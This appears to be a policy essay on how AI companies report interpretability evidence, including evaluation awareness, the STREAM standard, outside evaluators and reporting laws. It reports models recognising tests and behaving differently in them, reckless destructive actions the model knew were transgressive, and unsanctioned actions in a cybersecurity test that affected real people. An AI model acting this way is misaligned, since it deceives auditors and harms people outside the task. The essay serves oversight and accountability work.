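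The readouts do not seem to have had much effect on the overall verdict. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It gave an earlier finding more prominence. In the summary of its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that some of its reckless or destructive actions were transgressive. That sentence does not name the method or give its error rate.

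By November, Anthropic was reporting frequencies. According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, the readouts connected a sense of being in a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure this, but criticises confusing wording, incomplete results and a near-total lack of estimates of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

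The missing estimate could change how the audit's result should be interpreted. For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of the conversations it recognises as tests and 3% of others. If it recognises 43% of the audit conversations as tests, the audit will find misbehaviour in about 2.1% of them, but the rate in ordinary use will be closer to 3%. If recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, the audit's estimate needs no such correction.

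### The STREAM standard

Companies already have a checklist for reporting a different kind of safety evidence. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help people make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

The standard has 28 criteria in six categories, which cover how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people or other baselines performed, and how the company interpreted the results. McCaslin and colleagues wrote exemplary answers for companies to imitate. Outsiders can also use the criteria to judge companies' published reports.

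*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM standard. Each report included useful details that the others left out, so the companies could improve their reports by copying one another. All three were weak on examples of test material and on the exact conditions in which testers ran the model. The reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison provides a baseline but no evidence that the standard changes reporting.

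Much of STREAM would suit interpretability, including its requirements for baselines and details of how the company ran the test. But researchers have no answer key for a model's activations, as they usually do for questions on a biology benchmark. An interpretability version should therefore require companies to report their method's error rate on cases where the truth is known, such as models that researchers have trained to hide a particular goal.

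A checklist should also ask what result would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic's biological risk testing showed a modest improvement over the previous model, and Anthropic judged that the new model had not reached the next risk threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but wanted to know how high the scores would have had to be to change that judgment.

### What outside evaluators can check

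A company could fill in a reporting checklist as carelessly as an author does when no one at the journal reads it. Outside evaluators could check the answers against the company's records if they had enough access.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research before the model's release. It had ten business days of access through an API that showed the model's reasoning. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic employee (METR, 2026). Text from the model and information from the company may be enough for this assessment. To check an NLA readout, evaluators would also need the activations, which an ordinary API does not provide.

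METR's work is therefore not a check on everything in a system card. In its summary on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, METR says it did not try to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. METR receives no payment for these evaluations, which helps its independence, but Anthropic can review and edit the summaries before METR approves the final text.

Companies can give evaluators deeper access. In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR refers readers to a later assessment of AI research at Anthropic that drew on much more internal information. For interpretability, evaluators could work on the company's own computers, so the company would not have to hand over the model's weights. They could choose 50 transcripts at random, run the NLA on them and compare its output with that of another method.

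Evaluators also need to be free to publish unwelcome results. In August 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic described its own investigation in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which it released alongside an independent report. If companies released both kinds of report on disputed interpretability claims, readers could compare two accounts of the same transcripts.

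### What the law requires

American states and the European Union already require or encourage AI companies to report on safety. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York's law will take effect on January 1, 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

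| Rule | Main reports or audits | How it could affect an interpretability claim |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework; summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for new models; incident reports within 15 days | The claim may be part of a risk assessment, and the law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | A company's framework may rely on such evidence |
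| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Auditors may examine the evidence behind a company's safety decisions |
| EU code of practice | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | The company may count an interpretability analysis as an evaluation |

These duties mostly concern frameworks, risk assessments and incidents. They could cover interpretability when a company relies on it, but they contain nothing like a checklist for mechanistic claims. The EU's rule on random samples comes closest. If Anthropic had applied it to the readouts in its September card, it would have produced five randomly chosen cases to compare with the two it selected. However, the code requires companies to give the samples to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

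A mandate that applied only to interpretability evidence could discourage companies from publishing it, because even a preliminary finding would bring extra work and legal risk that a company could avoid by publishing nothing. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to state whether interpretability evidence influenced its safety decision, and accepting "no" as a complete answer.

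### Choosing a route

| Route | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A voluntary commitment by one company | It could start with the next system card | The company can drop it when an answer is embarrassing |
| A template that companies share | Readers can compare companies and see what each leaves out | Companies may agree only on easy items |
| Checks by outside evaluators | Someone can compare the answers with the activations | The company controls access unless a contract or law says otherwise |
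| A condition set by law | It also binds reluctant companies | Lawmakers may choose items that soon become outdated |

Confidentiality is a reasonable concern for some items. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted, and a description of how a safeguard works inside a model could help someone disable it. But the number of transcripts and the method's error rate would reveal little sensitive information. A company could give its more sensitive answers to an evaluator, who would publish only whether those answers supported the claim.

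Companies also release models quickly, so a checklist item that took people months to answer would be impractical. METR published summaries on three Claude models between September 1 and November 9, 2026. Evaluators can save time by starting on an early version of a model, but the company would then have to repeat the most important checks on the final one. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before it published them. Counting how often each pattern appears should take little extra time, because AI systems already do much of the analysis.

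Fuller reporting can make a company more credible, but it also gives critics more to criticise. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula reviewed Anthropic's June card and compared it with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula criticised Anthropic because outsiders could not reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results, and because it reported declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found similar limitations in the other companies' cards, but judged that Anthropic provided more information on comparisons between models and on test answers that had leaked into training data. A shared template would make it harder for a company to avoid criticism by publishing less.

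Companies may also worry that customers or regulators will take a completed form as proof that a model is safe. Lan and colleagues warn about this kind of false confidence in audits generally, and the stakes are higher when a company is deciding whether to release a model. A template should therefore put the main limitation next to the claim in the card's summary. In September, for example, Anthropic could have written that it had examined flagged transcripts from an early snapshot and had not measured how often the readouts were wrong.
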